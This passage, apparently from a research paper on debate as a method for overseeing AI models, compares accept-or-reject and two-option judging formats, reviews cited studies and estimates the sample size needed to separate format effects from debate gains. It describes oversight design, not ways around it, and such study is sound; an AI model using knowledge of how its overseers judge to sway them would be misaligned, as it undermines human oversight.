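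In practice, an overseer works like the judge without the answer key, because people need oversight methods for questions whose answers they do not already have. A grader with the key can measure how often a strong model is right, but its near-perfect agreement with the truth does not show whether a weaker judge could have reached the same verdicts, alone or with the help of a debate.

### Separating the effect of the format from the effect of debate

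The debate experiments give little evidence on how much the answer format affects the gain, because the studies that used different formats also used different judges, tasks and rules for debaters. Most had judges choose between two answers, whereas Elasky and colleagues used the accept-or-reject format.

The nearest evidence comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who got a four-point gain by combining two consultancies, one for each answer, while keeping the judge and stories the same. That comparison does not show whether the gain from debate would change.

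Debaters name both answers in their arguments, so hiding the options from the judge would not turn a two-answer debate into free response. A cleaner experiment would start with a freely written answer and a critique of it. In one condition, the judge would accept or reject that answer. In the other, it would choose between the same answer and an alternative, exactly one of which would be right. Each condition would also need an unaided judge for comparison. The amount of argument about each answer would have to be the same, so that the effect of a second critique was not mistaken for an effect of the format.

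Such an experiment would have to be large. In the graded-evidence model, a debate that raises d′ from 0.5 to 1 adds about 9 points to an unbiased judge's accuracy in the accept-or-reject format and 12 points in the two-option format. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this three-point difference between the gains, the experiment would need about 7,900 independent questions in each of its four groups. Using the same questions in all four groups would reduce the number needed if the judge's errors on a question were similar across formats.
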